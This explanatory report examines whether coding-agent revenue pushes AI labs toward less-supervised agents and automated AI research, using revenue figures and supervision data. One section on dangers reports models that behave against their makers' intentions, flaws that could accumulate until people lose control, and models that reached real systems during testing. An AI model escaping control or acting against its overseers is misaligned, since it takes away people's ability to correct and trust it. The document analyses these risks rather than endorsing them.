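# Coding revenue as an incentive to build autonomous agents and automate AI research

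## What is the claimed link between selling coding tools and automating AI research?

Frontier AI companies, or labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them sell software that writes computer programs, and programmers and their employers pay a lot for it. The same software also helps build the next AI model, because preparing training data, training the model and testing it require a great deal of code.

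The claim is that income from coding tools pushes a company towards AI that builds AI, even if nobody intends it, because improvements that make a coding tool easier to sell also make the company better at automating its own research. Mark Sullivan stated a version of this in June 2026, in Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding*. He wrote that coding tools bring in revenue that makes the labs attractive to investors, and also advance a longer-term bet on AI systems that improve themselves. He added that revenue may not be the labs' main motive. If he is right, coding revenue accompanies the work on self-improving AI but doesn't cause it.

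### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and tests code over many steps towards a goal a person has set. It consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and an ordinary program around the model, called the harness, which can open files and run commands on a computer.

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong total whenever a customer enters two discount codes, and a test for that case fails. A programmer opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and types "fix the failing test". The agent then works in a loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes this loop, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's rival product.

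1. The harness sends the model the request, together with a list of available tools and some notes on the project.
2. The model replies by asking for a tool: run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the output, error messages included, to the text.
3. The harness sends the whole text back to the model, longer now. The model asks to search for the file that calculates discounts, and then to read it.
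4. With the file's contents in the text, the model produces an edit, and the harness changes the file.
5. The model asks for the tests again. If they still fail, the loop continues with the new error message. If they pass, the model writes a closing message and the programmer takes over.

The agent may make hundreds of tool calls before that closing message, Bolin notes, and the programmer may have done nothing since typing four words. The programmer's involvement depends on a setting. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks permission before it edits a file or runs a command. In auto mode, which is the default in recent versions, a second AI component checks most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones while the work continues. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (February 2025), promised to keep the user "in the loop at every step". In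 what follows, "supervision" means the time people spend approving, steering or reviewing an agent's work.

Autocomplete and chatbots leave much more of the work to the programmer than agents do. An autocomplete tool proposes the next few lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each proposal. A chatbot writes longer pieces of code, but the programmer has to copy them into the project, run them, and paste back any error messages. An agent adds code to the project and checks it itself, which is why it can work alone.

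The change took about five years:

- June 2021: GitHub (2021), a platform where programmers store and share code, previewed Copilot, an autocomplete tool that ran on an OpenAI model and suggested whole lines or functions.
- 2023 to 2025: programmers used chatbots for short snippets and pasted the results into their editors, including at Anthropic, as the company recalls in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).
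- February 2025: Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited preview.
- April 2025: OpenAI released Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the programmer's own machine.
- February 2026: Cursor, a company that sells a code editor, launched agents that each run on their own computer in the cloud and work for hours.

*The third era of AI software development* (Truell, 2026) reports that Cursor had about 2.5 times as many autocomplete users as agent users in March 2025, and twice as many agent users as autocomplete users less than a year later. Michael Truell also forecasts that agents will soon do the vast majority of development work. He runs Cursor and sells the agents, so his forecast deserves less weight than the user counts.

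### Tokens, run rates and time horizons

A token is the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a word or a piece of one. Providers usually bill by the token. Charging for usage instead of a fixed subscription is called consumption pricing. When Claude Code launched, the model behind it cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Agents use tokens quickly because the harness resends the conversation at every step. In a hypothetical job of twenty steps, each adding 2,000 tokens, the harness sends 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, and so on up to 40,000. That makes 420,000 tokens sent for 40,000 tokens of distinct text, which costs $1.26 at $3 per million, not counting the closing message. Bolin explains that the servers can reuse most of the earlier computation, which removes much of this cost.

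Companies in this business usually quote their income as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, a 2025 profile of Anthropic's chief executive, puts the company's run rate at $1.4 billion in March 2025 and nearly $4.5 billion in July. The July figure corresponds to roughly $375 million in a month, not $4.5 billion already earned. A run rate overstates a year's income if growth stops and customers leave.

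A time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, collects tasks, records how long skilled people need for them, and works out the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for its best model of March 2024 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Twelve hours is the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner. Anthropic describes these as tasks that models "can reliably complete", which is too generous because the model fails half the time at that length. Anthropic does give the 50% figure in a footnote, and reports that the trend looks the same at 80%.

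Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of developing AI models. Anthropic divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Research requires what researchers call taste or research judgment, the skill of choosing worthwhile problems and experiments and reading the results correctly.

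If automation goes far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs and builds a more capable successor. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and quickly pass human intelligence. People use the term loosely, which causes confusion. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026) it covers any process in which AI contributes to its own development and the improved AI then contributes more, which is clearly under way. Anthropic reserves it for a system that could build its successor without help, and wrote in June that "we are not there yet". *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a dividing line between the two. Progress gets harder over time, so the process amplifies itself only if each gain in AI's research ability raises research productivity enough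 to outweigh the added difficulty. Below that threshold, AI help is ordinary acceleration.

### The argument in five premises

With those terms in hand, the claim about incentives breaks into five parts, and each of them could turn out false.

1. Coding brings in a large share of the companies' income. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* (August 2026) linked the size of Anthropic's coming share sale to coders' willingness to pay a lot for Claude. That is one company. Google and Meta live on advertising, and the premise could hold for Anthropic and fail for them. The question to settle is how much of the labs' income comes from coding.

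2. That income grows when agents work longer with less supervision. Consumption pricing gives a reason to expect it, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (May 2026), reported that enterprise customers now pay by the token for coding agents. Truell supplies another reason: a programmer who must answer an agent at every step can run only a few at once. But Willison also passed on stories of companies surprised by their bills, and a customer who gets a shock may cut back. So one has to ask why, and how dependably, coding income grows with longer and less supervised work.

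3. The skills that sell are the skills that automate AI research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, argued that AI systems now code well enough "to automate a major component of AI R&D", meaning research and development. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. The weak point is research judgment, which a customer with a broken checkout page does not obviously pay for. The test is whether the skills sold to programmers include the ones that AI research most lacks.

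4. The income and the tools flow back into research. At Claude Code's launch Anthropic offered customers "the same powerful tools we use to build and improve Claude". In September 2026 OpenAI published an account of how its own researchers use coding agents, on which Willison (2026) commented that this had been the year such work "really took off" there. Tools clearly flow back. Whether the money does, and whether the resulting loop is strong enough to sustain itself, is a separate question.

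5. The companies would act differently without the coding income. Everything hangs on this one, and it is the hardest to check. The rival account appears in a 2025 forum post, *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*: everybody serious about winning the race is trying to automate AI research, and other products exist to raise capital or earn money. On that account the goal came first, and coding tools are a convenient way to pay for it. Investors certainly fund the goal directly. Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that pursues self-improving AI, raised $650 million, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Two questions test the premise: whether the companies would automate AI research without coding revenue, and what they did when caution could cost them income.

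The first four premises can all be true while the fifth is false. In that case, coding income would still speed up the research by paying for computing power, but it would not be the reason companies do the research. The companies' own descriptions of the link are relevant to the fourth and fifth premises, though they need some discounting because the companies are explaining themselves to investors.

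### Why automated AI research counts as dangerous

Automating AI research raises concerns that an ordinary product would not, and the first is speed. In Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought explains how progress could accelerate. Perhaps a few dozen top researchers drive the biggest advances in AI today. A company with an AI system as good as one of them could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation could design a better one. This runaway process is called an intelligence explosion. OpenAI described it in its 2023 safety framework, warning that a burst of new capabilities could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". Testing a model for dangerous abilities and writing a law both take people and time. Little is known about how large the speed-up would be, and estimates vary widely. Transformer cites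 one, from interviews with AI researchers, of 2 to 20 times the present pace, while Davidson considers a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year possible.

The second worry is that people lose track of what they have built. Researchers already struggle to explain how current models arrive at their outputs, and if AI systems design the next models, people will think through fewer of the design choices. Today's models are occasionally misaligned, meaning they behave in ways that go against their makers' intentions. Anthropic concedes that such flaws could accumulate across generations, becoming more common and harder to understand, until people can no longer control the systems. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported several recent cases relevant to this concern, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models reached real systems during testing.

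Davidson raises a third possibility, that once internal systems drive most progress, a company might keep its best models secret, and outsiders would no longer see how much progress it had made. Commercial pressure may help with this, because a company that needs customers has a reason to release its best work.

People inside the companies share at least part of the concern. The signatories of Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Clark, alongside the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In its prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that using AI to build later models could pose a considerable safety risk, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal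 Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (November 2026). The company said it manages that risk through its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as models reach set capability thresholds.

### The case for an ordinary productivity gain

Many informed people think this is overblown. They see coding agents as the latest in a long line of tools that includes compilers and search engines, with a person still deciding what to build. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, collects several of their views. Its central point is the gap between agents that carry out requests while engineers organise and evaluate the work, and agents that run the whole effort themselves. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of a startup that works on automating software engineering, named shortages of data and computing power as the obstacles. Ethan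 Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw both "some marketing" and sincere belief in Anthropic's account.

Some of the older sceptical evidence is out of date. Ege Erdil, Barnett's co-founder, said in the Transformer article that models were very far from doing even fairly simple software tasks on their own, which is no longer true. His other objection, that automating researchers does not produce more chips, has held up better. An experiment that needs ten thousand chips for a week still needs them if an AI system designed it. Davidson, who takes the danger seriously, calls limited computing power the strongest objection to his own scenario.

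Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. It says researchers mostly scale something up, find out what breaks and fix it, and that agents are good at this kind of work. This seems right but incomplete. Anthropic also admits that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about goals, and that human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of the code. Of the futures it sketched in June, it judged the most likely to be one in which AI does much of the development while people still set the direction. Apart from the speed, this is close to what the sceptics expect.

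In *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found no consensus among experts on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. It cautioned that new data may not resolve the dispute, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who holds the productivity view can still fully accept the first two premises. They would agree that coding income pushes the companies towards agents that run longer with fewer people supervising them, but dispute whether such agents will ever learn to choose the experiments.

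## How much of the labs' income comes from coding?

The first premise, that coding brings in a large share of the labs' income, is much truer of some labs than others. It needs careful checking because companies and reporters use run rate, booked revenue and share of tokens almost interchangeably, and the three measures can support different conclusions.

### Three measures that people confuse

Booked revenue, the income a company records for a past period under accounting rules, is the most reliable of the three. Anthropic reported its booked revenue in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. According to Financial Express (2026), it was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reported that an amended filing a week later gave revenue of $33.24 billion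 for the first nine months of 2026.

A run rate depends on which period of sales a company scales up to a full year. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) explains that this period can be a quarter, a month or a single day. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes OpenAI's method as adding income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage.

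OpenAI's reported growth depends on the measure used. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the run rate rose 70% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026). Booked revenue for the same quarter rose nearly 50%, to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Both can be right, because a run rate taken at the end of a fast quarter ignores the slower weeks at its start. Leaked run rates also conflict. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* noted one report of about $50 billion for the end of September and another of $70 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said it was close to $50 billion, so the higher figure was probably wrong or measured something else.

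Coding's share of tokens measures how much text the models process for coding, regardless of what customers pay. Coding agents resend the same text repeatedly, often at a discount, so this measure can overstate coding's share of income. Suppose that 60 million of every 100 million tokens a lab handles are for coding, at an average of $0.50 per million, and the other 40 million earn $2 per million. Coding then accounts for 60% of the tokens but only $30 of every $110 in income, or 27%. Prices also change quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that Anthropic's newer model does a customer's task for 40% less than the one before it, so the amount of coding work could grow substantially while the income from it stayed flat.

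### Anthropic

The best official figure is from February 2026, when Anthropic put Claude Code's run rate at over $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year (quoted in Willison, 2026). The whole company's run rate that day was $14 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*, so Claude Code brought in about 18% of Anthropic's income.

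All later figures come from outside Anthropic. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts Claude Code above $6 billion at the end of March, $10 billion at the end of April and $14 billion in June, without naming a source. It gives about $65 billion for the whole company at the end of July. *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates about $30 billion for the whole company by March.

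| Date (2026) | Claude Code run rate | Anthropic run rate | Claude Code's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | over $2.5 billion (Anthropic) | $14 billion (Anthropic) | about 18% |
| End of March | over $6 billion (outside estimate) | about $30 billion (outside estimate) | about 20% |
| June and July | over $14 billion in June (outside estimate) | about $65 billion at end of July (outside estimate) | about 22%, or more if the June total was lower |

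If the estimates are even roughly right, Claude Code's revenue grew more than fivefold in four months, but its share of Anthropic's revenue hardly changed because the rest of the company was growing almost as fast. Much of that other growth probably came from coding too.

This is because Claude Code is only one of the ways in which programmers pay for Anthropic's models. Suppose a programmer works in Cursor and picks a Claude model there. The programmer pays Cursor, Cursor pays Anthropic for the tokens, and Anthropic records a sale of model access, with nothing added to Claude Code's total. The same happens when a large company builds its own coding agent on top of Claude. Sales of this kind go through the API, the connection that lets other companies' software call a model, and 虎嗅网 describes them as the main part of Anthropic's income. (It follows that nobody should add Cursor's revenue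 to Anthropic's to get a total for the market, since some of the same dollars would count twice.)

Three press accounts of Anthropic's filings don't report how much of its API income comes from coding. Financial Express reports that customers bought 48% of Anthropic's revenue through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the first half of 2026, and Observer reports that usage-based sales made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) picks out the most striking figures from nearly 440 pages, and a coding share isn't among them. It would have been an obvious figure to report, so Anthropic probably didn't publish one, but the press may have left it out.

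Spending by Anthropic's largest customers offers a rough check. The top five brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average, and none brought in more than 10%. Rijo reports that employers pay under $75 a month on average for each person who uses Claude Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for work other than coding. At that price, a company would need about 2.5 million such users to spend $1.7 billion in nine months, and almost no company has that many employees. The biggest customers must be buying tokens in bulk, either for their own programmers or for products that they sell to others.

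Some of those products have nothing to do with coding, and some of the buyers aren't ordinary customers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks this group likely includes rival labs training models on Claude's answers. So coding very likely makes up well over a fifth of Anthropic's income, but nobody outside the company can say with confidence whether it makes up more than half.

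### OpenAI

OpenAI, by contrast, started with a chatbot for the general public. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, a figure OpenAI disclosed in December. Sacra estimated Codex's run rate at $1 billion in January 2026, when OpenAI's was a little over $20 billion, so Codex brought in about 5% of the company's income.

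This changed in the third quarter. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese report, relays an interview in which Friar said that business customers and consumers now each bring in about half of revenue, and that business revenue had doubled since the second quarter while consumer revenue had grown 20%. If each side brought in $5 billion of the third quarter's $10 billion, then businesses brought in about $2.5 billion and consumers about $4.2 billion in the second quarter, which matches the $6.7 billion that OpenAI reportedly took in. By this estimate, businesses supplied about three quarters of the growth. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that Brockman credits the company's new coding agents with the improvement. Before that, he said, "we weren't really even in the conversation" in coding.

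Codex use has also grown quickly. 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) reports that weekly users rose from about 600,000 at the start of the year to more than 5 million in early June. By late August there were 20 million. But not all of this use is coding. About a fifth of the June users were office workers rather than developers, and some of OpenAI's user milestones over the summer counted Codex together with ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. OpenAI has also folded Codex into ChatGPT, so a subscriber who uses both pays a single fee that can't be cleanly divided between them.

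Coding is probably not yet OpenAI's largest source of revenue. Consumer subscriptions bring in somewhat less than $5 billion a quarter, after subtracting a few hundred million dollars of advertising from the consumer half of its revenue. For coding to bring in more, it would have to make up nearly all of the business half, which also includes ordinary ChatGPT accounts for office staff, model access for other companies' products, and cybersecurity tools. A fair number of individuals presumably subscribe to use Codex, which narrows the gap a little, but it would take a lot of them to close it.

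### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, of which about $265 billion came from advertising. Meta reported about $165 billion, nearly all of it from advertising. Neither company separately reports revenue from coding tools. If each earned as much from them as the highest estimate for Claude Code, $14 billion a year, that would be only 4% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue and under 9% of Meta's.

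Google profits from coding indirectly. It sells Claude through its cloud marketplace, and Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Meta and Microsoft are customers that spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology, according to an October analysis of the prospectus in Hindustan Times (2026). Meta therefore has a commercial reason to want good coding agents of its own, because it could then spend less on Anthropic's technology.

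xAI is now part of SpaceX, the rocket company, which has also bought Cursor. The purchase gives SpaceX a real coding business. Sacra put Cursor's run rate at $2 billion early in 2026, before subtracting whatever Cursor pays to the companies whose models it uses. Anthropic, though, has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use its chips, or some $37 billion a year, although it can withdraw from early 2027 with 90 days' notice. SpaceX therefore stands to earn many times more from renting computers to a leading seller of coding agents than Cursor was earning from selling its own. Cursor may well bring in more than xAI's chatbot, Grok, but that is a guess.

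### The slowdown in autumn 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from over 140% to 47%, and the increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Existing customers still spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, but Anthropic has made very large commitments on computing power that assume fast growth.

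One explanation is that large customers are leaving, or at least using less. Meta and Microsoft have been pushing their staff towards in-house tools, Hindustan Times reports, and companies generally have begun to watch their AI bills and limit their engineers' AI use. A company that gets a quarter of its income from five customers is exposed to decisions like these.

Another is that customers moved to OpenAI. TickerTrends, a data tracker that 虎嗅网 cites, found that Claude Code grew 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August while Codex grew 20.8%. Hindustan Times reported that Codex's daily usage rose tenfold between early August and late October. This presumably refers to the amount of work rather than the number of users, since ten times as many users would outnumber ChatGPT's paying subscribers.

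Two estimates of how business spending divides between Anthropic and OpenAI disagree, and neither covers coding alone. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, found that among about 120,000 companies using both labs' tools, Anthropic's share of spending fell from three quarters at the beginning of the year to about half by September. OpenRouter's customers are probably the ones who find it easiest to switch between labs. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, still puts Anthropic ahead, with 55% of what businesses spend on models through APIs, compared with 31% for OpenAI. Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic and relied partly on a survey of nearly 400 people.

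Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises a more worrying possibility, that demand for Claude Code and its sister products is nearing saturation. The revenue totals don't really support this yet. Anthropic and OpenAI together added about $7.8 billion in the second quarter and about $8.7 billion in the third. This is only a rough check, because the two companies count revenue differently and OpenAI's figure includes its consumer business, but it looks more like customers are changing suppliers than running out of uses.

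Labs' revenue seems to depend heavily on the quality of their models. Zvi attributed Anthropic's weak quarter partly to models that people disliked while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them, and he expected Opus 5.5 to bring growth back. Later, OpenAI's growth stalled too. Its run rate at the end of November was still roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. People familiar with the business blamed the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. Forlini mentions an early tester who would not recommend it over Opus 5.5 for coding. If customers switch this readily, a lab that depends on coding income risks losing it by letting its coding model fall behind for even a few months, so the pressure to improve the model is stronger than the size of the income alone would suggest.

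### Where coding is the largest stream

Coding is probably Anthropic's largest revenue stream. This is close to certain if one sorts revenue by what customers use the models for, because coding only has to beat the next biggest use, and Claude Code alone already accounts for about a fifth of the total. It is less clear whether coding brings in more than everything else combined.

Coding is probably not OpenAI's main source of income at the end of 2026, since ChatGPT subscriptions still bring in more. Coding agents do appear to have been its main source of growth in the third quarter, and a company seeking growth before a share sale may care more about that than about total income. Coding is not the main source of income for Google, Meta or SpaceX as a whole, though it could be for SpaceX's AI business.

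## Why does coding income grow when agents work longer with less supervision?

Under consumption pricing, Anthropic and OpenAI earn money for the tokens a coding agent uses while it runs. A programmer has to start each run, answer the agent's questions and check its work, so the programmer's working day limits how much agent work a lab can sell them. The lab can sell more if each run lasts longer or takes up less of the programmer's time.

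### The income from one programmer

A simple formula describes this:

daily income per developer = (attention available ÷ attention needed per run) × length of run × price per minute of run

The fraction in brackets is the number of runs a programmer can supervise in a day. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a programmer can spare 240 minutes a day for supervising agents, each run needs 10 of those minutes, a run lasts 30 minutes, and the agent costs $0.10 for every minute it works. The programmer can supervise 24 runs, which makes 720 minutes of agent work and earns the lab $72. A better agent might need only 5 minutes of attention and work for 60 minutes at a time. The programmer can now supervise 48 runs, or 2,880 minutes of agent work, and the lab earns $288. Halving the attention doubles the income, and doubling the length doubles it again. (Since 2,880 minutes is 48 hours,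 six agents would have to work side by side through an eight-hour day.)

Most of that extra income would be profit before research costs. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying for the computing that served its customers, according to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026).

The formula leaves out the extra checking that longer runs usually need. Suppose each run takes 4 minutes to set up, plus 0.2 minutes of checking for every minute the agent works. A 30-minute run still needs 10 minutes of attention. A 60-minute run needs 16, so the programmer can supervise 15 of them and the lab earns $90, compared with $144 without the extra checking. However long the runs get, the lab can't earn more than $120 a day, because the programmer can check only 1,200 minutes of agent work in 240 minutes.

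Quicker checking raises that limit. If checking takes 0.1 minutes per minute of work, the 60-minute run needs 10 minutes of attention, the lab earns $144, and the limit rises to $240. A lab that wants more income from each programmer therefore has to both lengthen runs and reduce the time people spend reading what the agent did.

### Where the formula fails

A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra when an agent works for another hour, so the lab bears the cost. Subscriptions of $10 to $20 a month also bring in modest revenue. Willison noted that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but only 50 million paying consumer subscribers. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models at higher API prices. By then, both had ways to make large customers, who tend to sign for a year, pay those prices instead of getting the earlier steep discounts.

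Enterprise customers supplied only a little over half of Claude Code's revenue in February, according to Anthropic (2026), and many of the remaining users were presumably on fixed plans. The company has since narrowed what those plans cover. *Anthropic is Preparing for IPO and We Should Be Worried* (Schmalbach, 2026) describes two changes. In April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with outside agent programs such as OpenClaw, which had strained its computing capacity. It then announced a change to scripted use of Claude Code, in which a program starts the agent, often with nobody at the keyboard. From 15 June, such use would draw on a separate monthly credit and then be charged at rates like those of the API. Interactive use, which a person usually watches, stayed within the flat-price subscription, so Anthropic's income from subscribers now depends on unattended use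 in particular.

The formula also assumes that the lab has computing power to spare. When chips are short, giving one customer an extra hour takes it from another, so a longer run raises the lab's income only if it brings in more per hour of chip time. The shortage may not last. Grandhi counts nearly $266 billion in fixed or minimum payments that Anthropic has promised for computing, and The Indian Express (2026) notes that the company must make most such payments however much its customers use. Once the chips arrive, idle ones cost money, and agents that run for hours are a good way to use them.

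Prices have also been falling. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September 2026, after a fivefold cut by OpenAI in July. It also cites data from Morningstar, an investment research firm, showing that the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. If the price of a minute of agent work falls by 90%, the lab must sell ten times as many minutes to earn the same amount. A Morningstar analyst thought that usage was growing fast enough to make up for a cut of that size.

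However, Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) points out that when Opus 5.5 does a task for 40% less, a customer can either hand over more tasks or keep the difference. Anthropic needs about 67% more tasks to earn the same revenue. Falling prices give a lab more reason to seek longer, less supervised work, but they also make its income from that work less certain.

Customers pay for the tokens an agent uses even when its run fails. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It counted a session as a verified success only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. By this measure, novices succeeded 15% of the time, and users rated intermediate or higher succeeded 28% to 33% of the time. This strict definition makes failure look more common than it was, since 77% of novices' sessions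 and over 90% of those at intermediate level or higher at least partly succeeded.

Failures raise the price of a usable result. If a $6 run works half the time, the customer pays an average of $12 for each success and also spends time finding and cleaning up the failures. Since models fail more often on longer tasks, lengthening the runs can increase a lab's income at first but later lose it the customer.

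### What Anthropic's revenue can and can't show

Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by use in 2025, or 83% of its revenue, and about $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, or 80%, according to Huxiu. Financial Express reported that Anthropic calls this its "pay-for-intelligence" model and expects it to supply "the substantial majority of total revenue for the foreseeable future". Some of this revenue comes from companies that build chatbots and document tools on Claude, and their spending doesn't depend on programmers' attention.

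Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of approximately 900% as of September 2026. This is the amount that customers from a year ago pay now, divided by what they paid then. Customers who left count as zero, and new customers are excluded. Suppose three customers paid $50, $30 and $20 a year ago. One has left, and the others now pay $800 and $100. Retention is $900 divided by $100, or 900%.

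The example also shows a weakness of the measure, since one customer accounts for nearly all the growth. Anthropic's growth was broader, with the number of customers who brought in at least $100,000 a year rising from about 950 to more than 11,900. But Claude Code had only been on general sale since May 2025, so many customers would still have been trying it out a year before the measurement. Large customers also lost their discounts in spring 2026, which would raise their bills for the same work. Longer runs probably contributed to the 900%, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

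*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company where Claude Code spending rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure is more than eleven times the average employers pay per person using Claude Enterprise for other work, which Rijo put at under $75 a month. The company set no token limits, and He and colleagues consider it an unusually favourable place for AI tools, so a typical employer probably pays less. Even its April spending was far below the $288 a day in the worked example, or about $6,000 a month.

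He and colleagues also compared spending with the number of pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer proposes and colleagues usually check before accepting. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same months, while spending rose about 20 times, so the company was paying roughly twelve times as much for each one. Pull requests also got longer, but their median length less than doubled. Most likely, agents were doing much more reading, testing and retrying for each change. This fits the income formula, though the figures would look the same if much of the extra work was waste.

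Grandhi links the growth in Claude Code spending to agents taking on longer and more complex tasks. Grandhi also reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter came from models released in the previous six months. Customers evidently move to new models quickly, so a lab has to keep improving them. That doesn't confirm the link to longer tasks, since customers may equally choose a new model because it makes fewer mistakes or does the same job for less.

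### How long the agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) directly measured how long Claude Code works without a person by timing its turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed in months. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter after mid-January while the number of users was doubling.

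These long turns can't explain much of the income. If one turn in a thousand lasted an hour, those turns would add 3.6 seconds to the average turn, and half of all turns last 45 seconds or more. Growth in interactive use must come mostly from more users, more turns, more tokens per minute and perhaps turns of several minutes. The study covers only interactive sessions. Anthropic's later study also excluded non-interactive use, which it described as a substantial share of activity, so there is no public measurement of the runs that most resemble the worked example.

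The figures on approvals fit the formula better. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people stop approving every action and start watching for problems instead. This is plausible, although people who keep using the tool for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. A user who approves each action has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse permission instead.

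The length of the longest turns rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as evidence that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic's staff know the tool well and have a strong incentive to make it work, so customers may not do as well. But if Anthropic is even partly right, a lab can earn more from an existing model by getting customers to supervise it less.

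How much work an agent does also depends on the customer's skill. In the study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to twelve actions and 3,200 words. Experts thus get more agent work for each minute of attention while still deciding what the agent should build. Claude rated the users' expertise by reading the sessions, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the direction of the difference.

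### Products that ask for less

In February, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Recent versions start in auto mode, so a programmer who wants to approve every action has to select that option.

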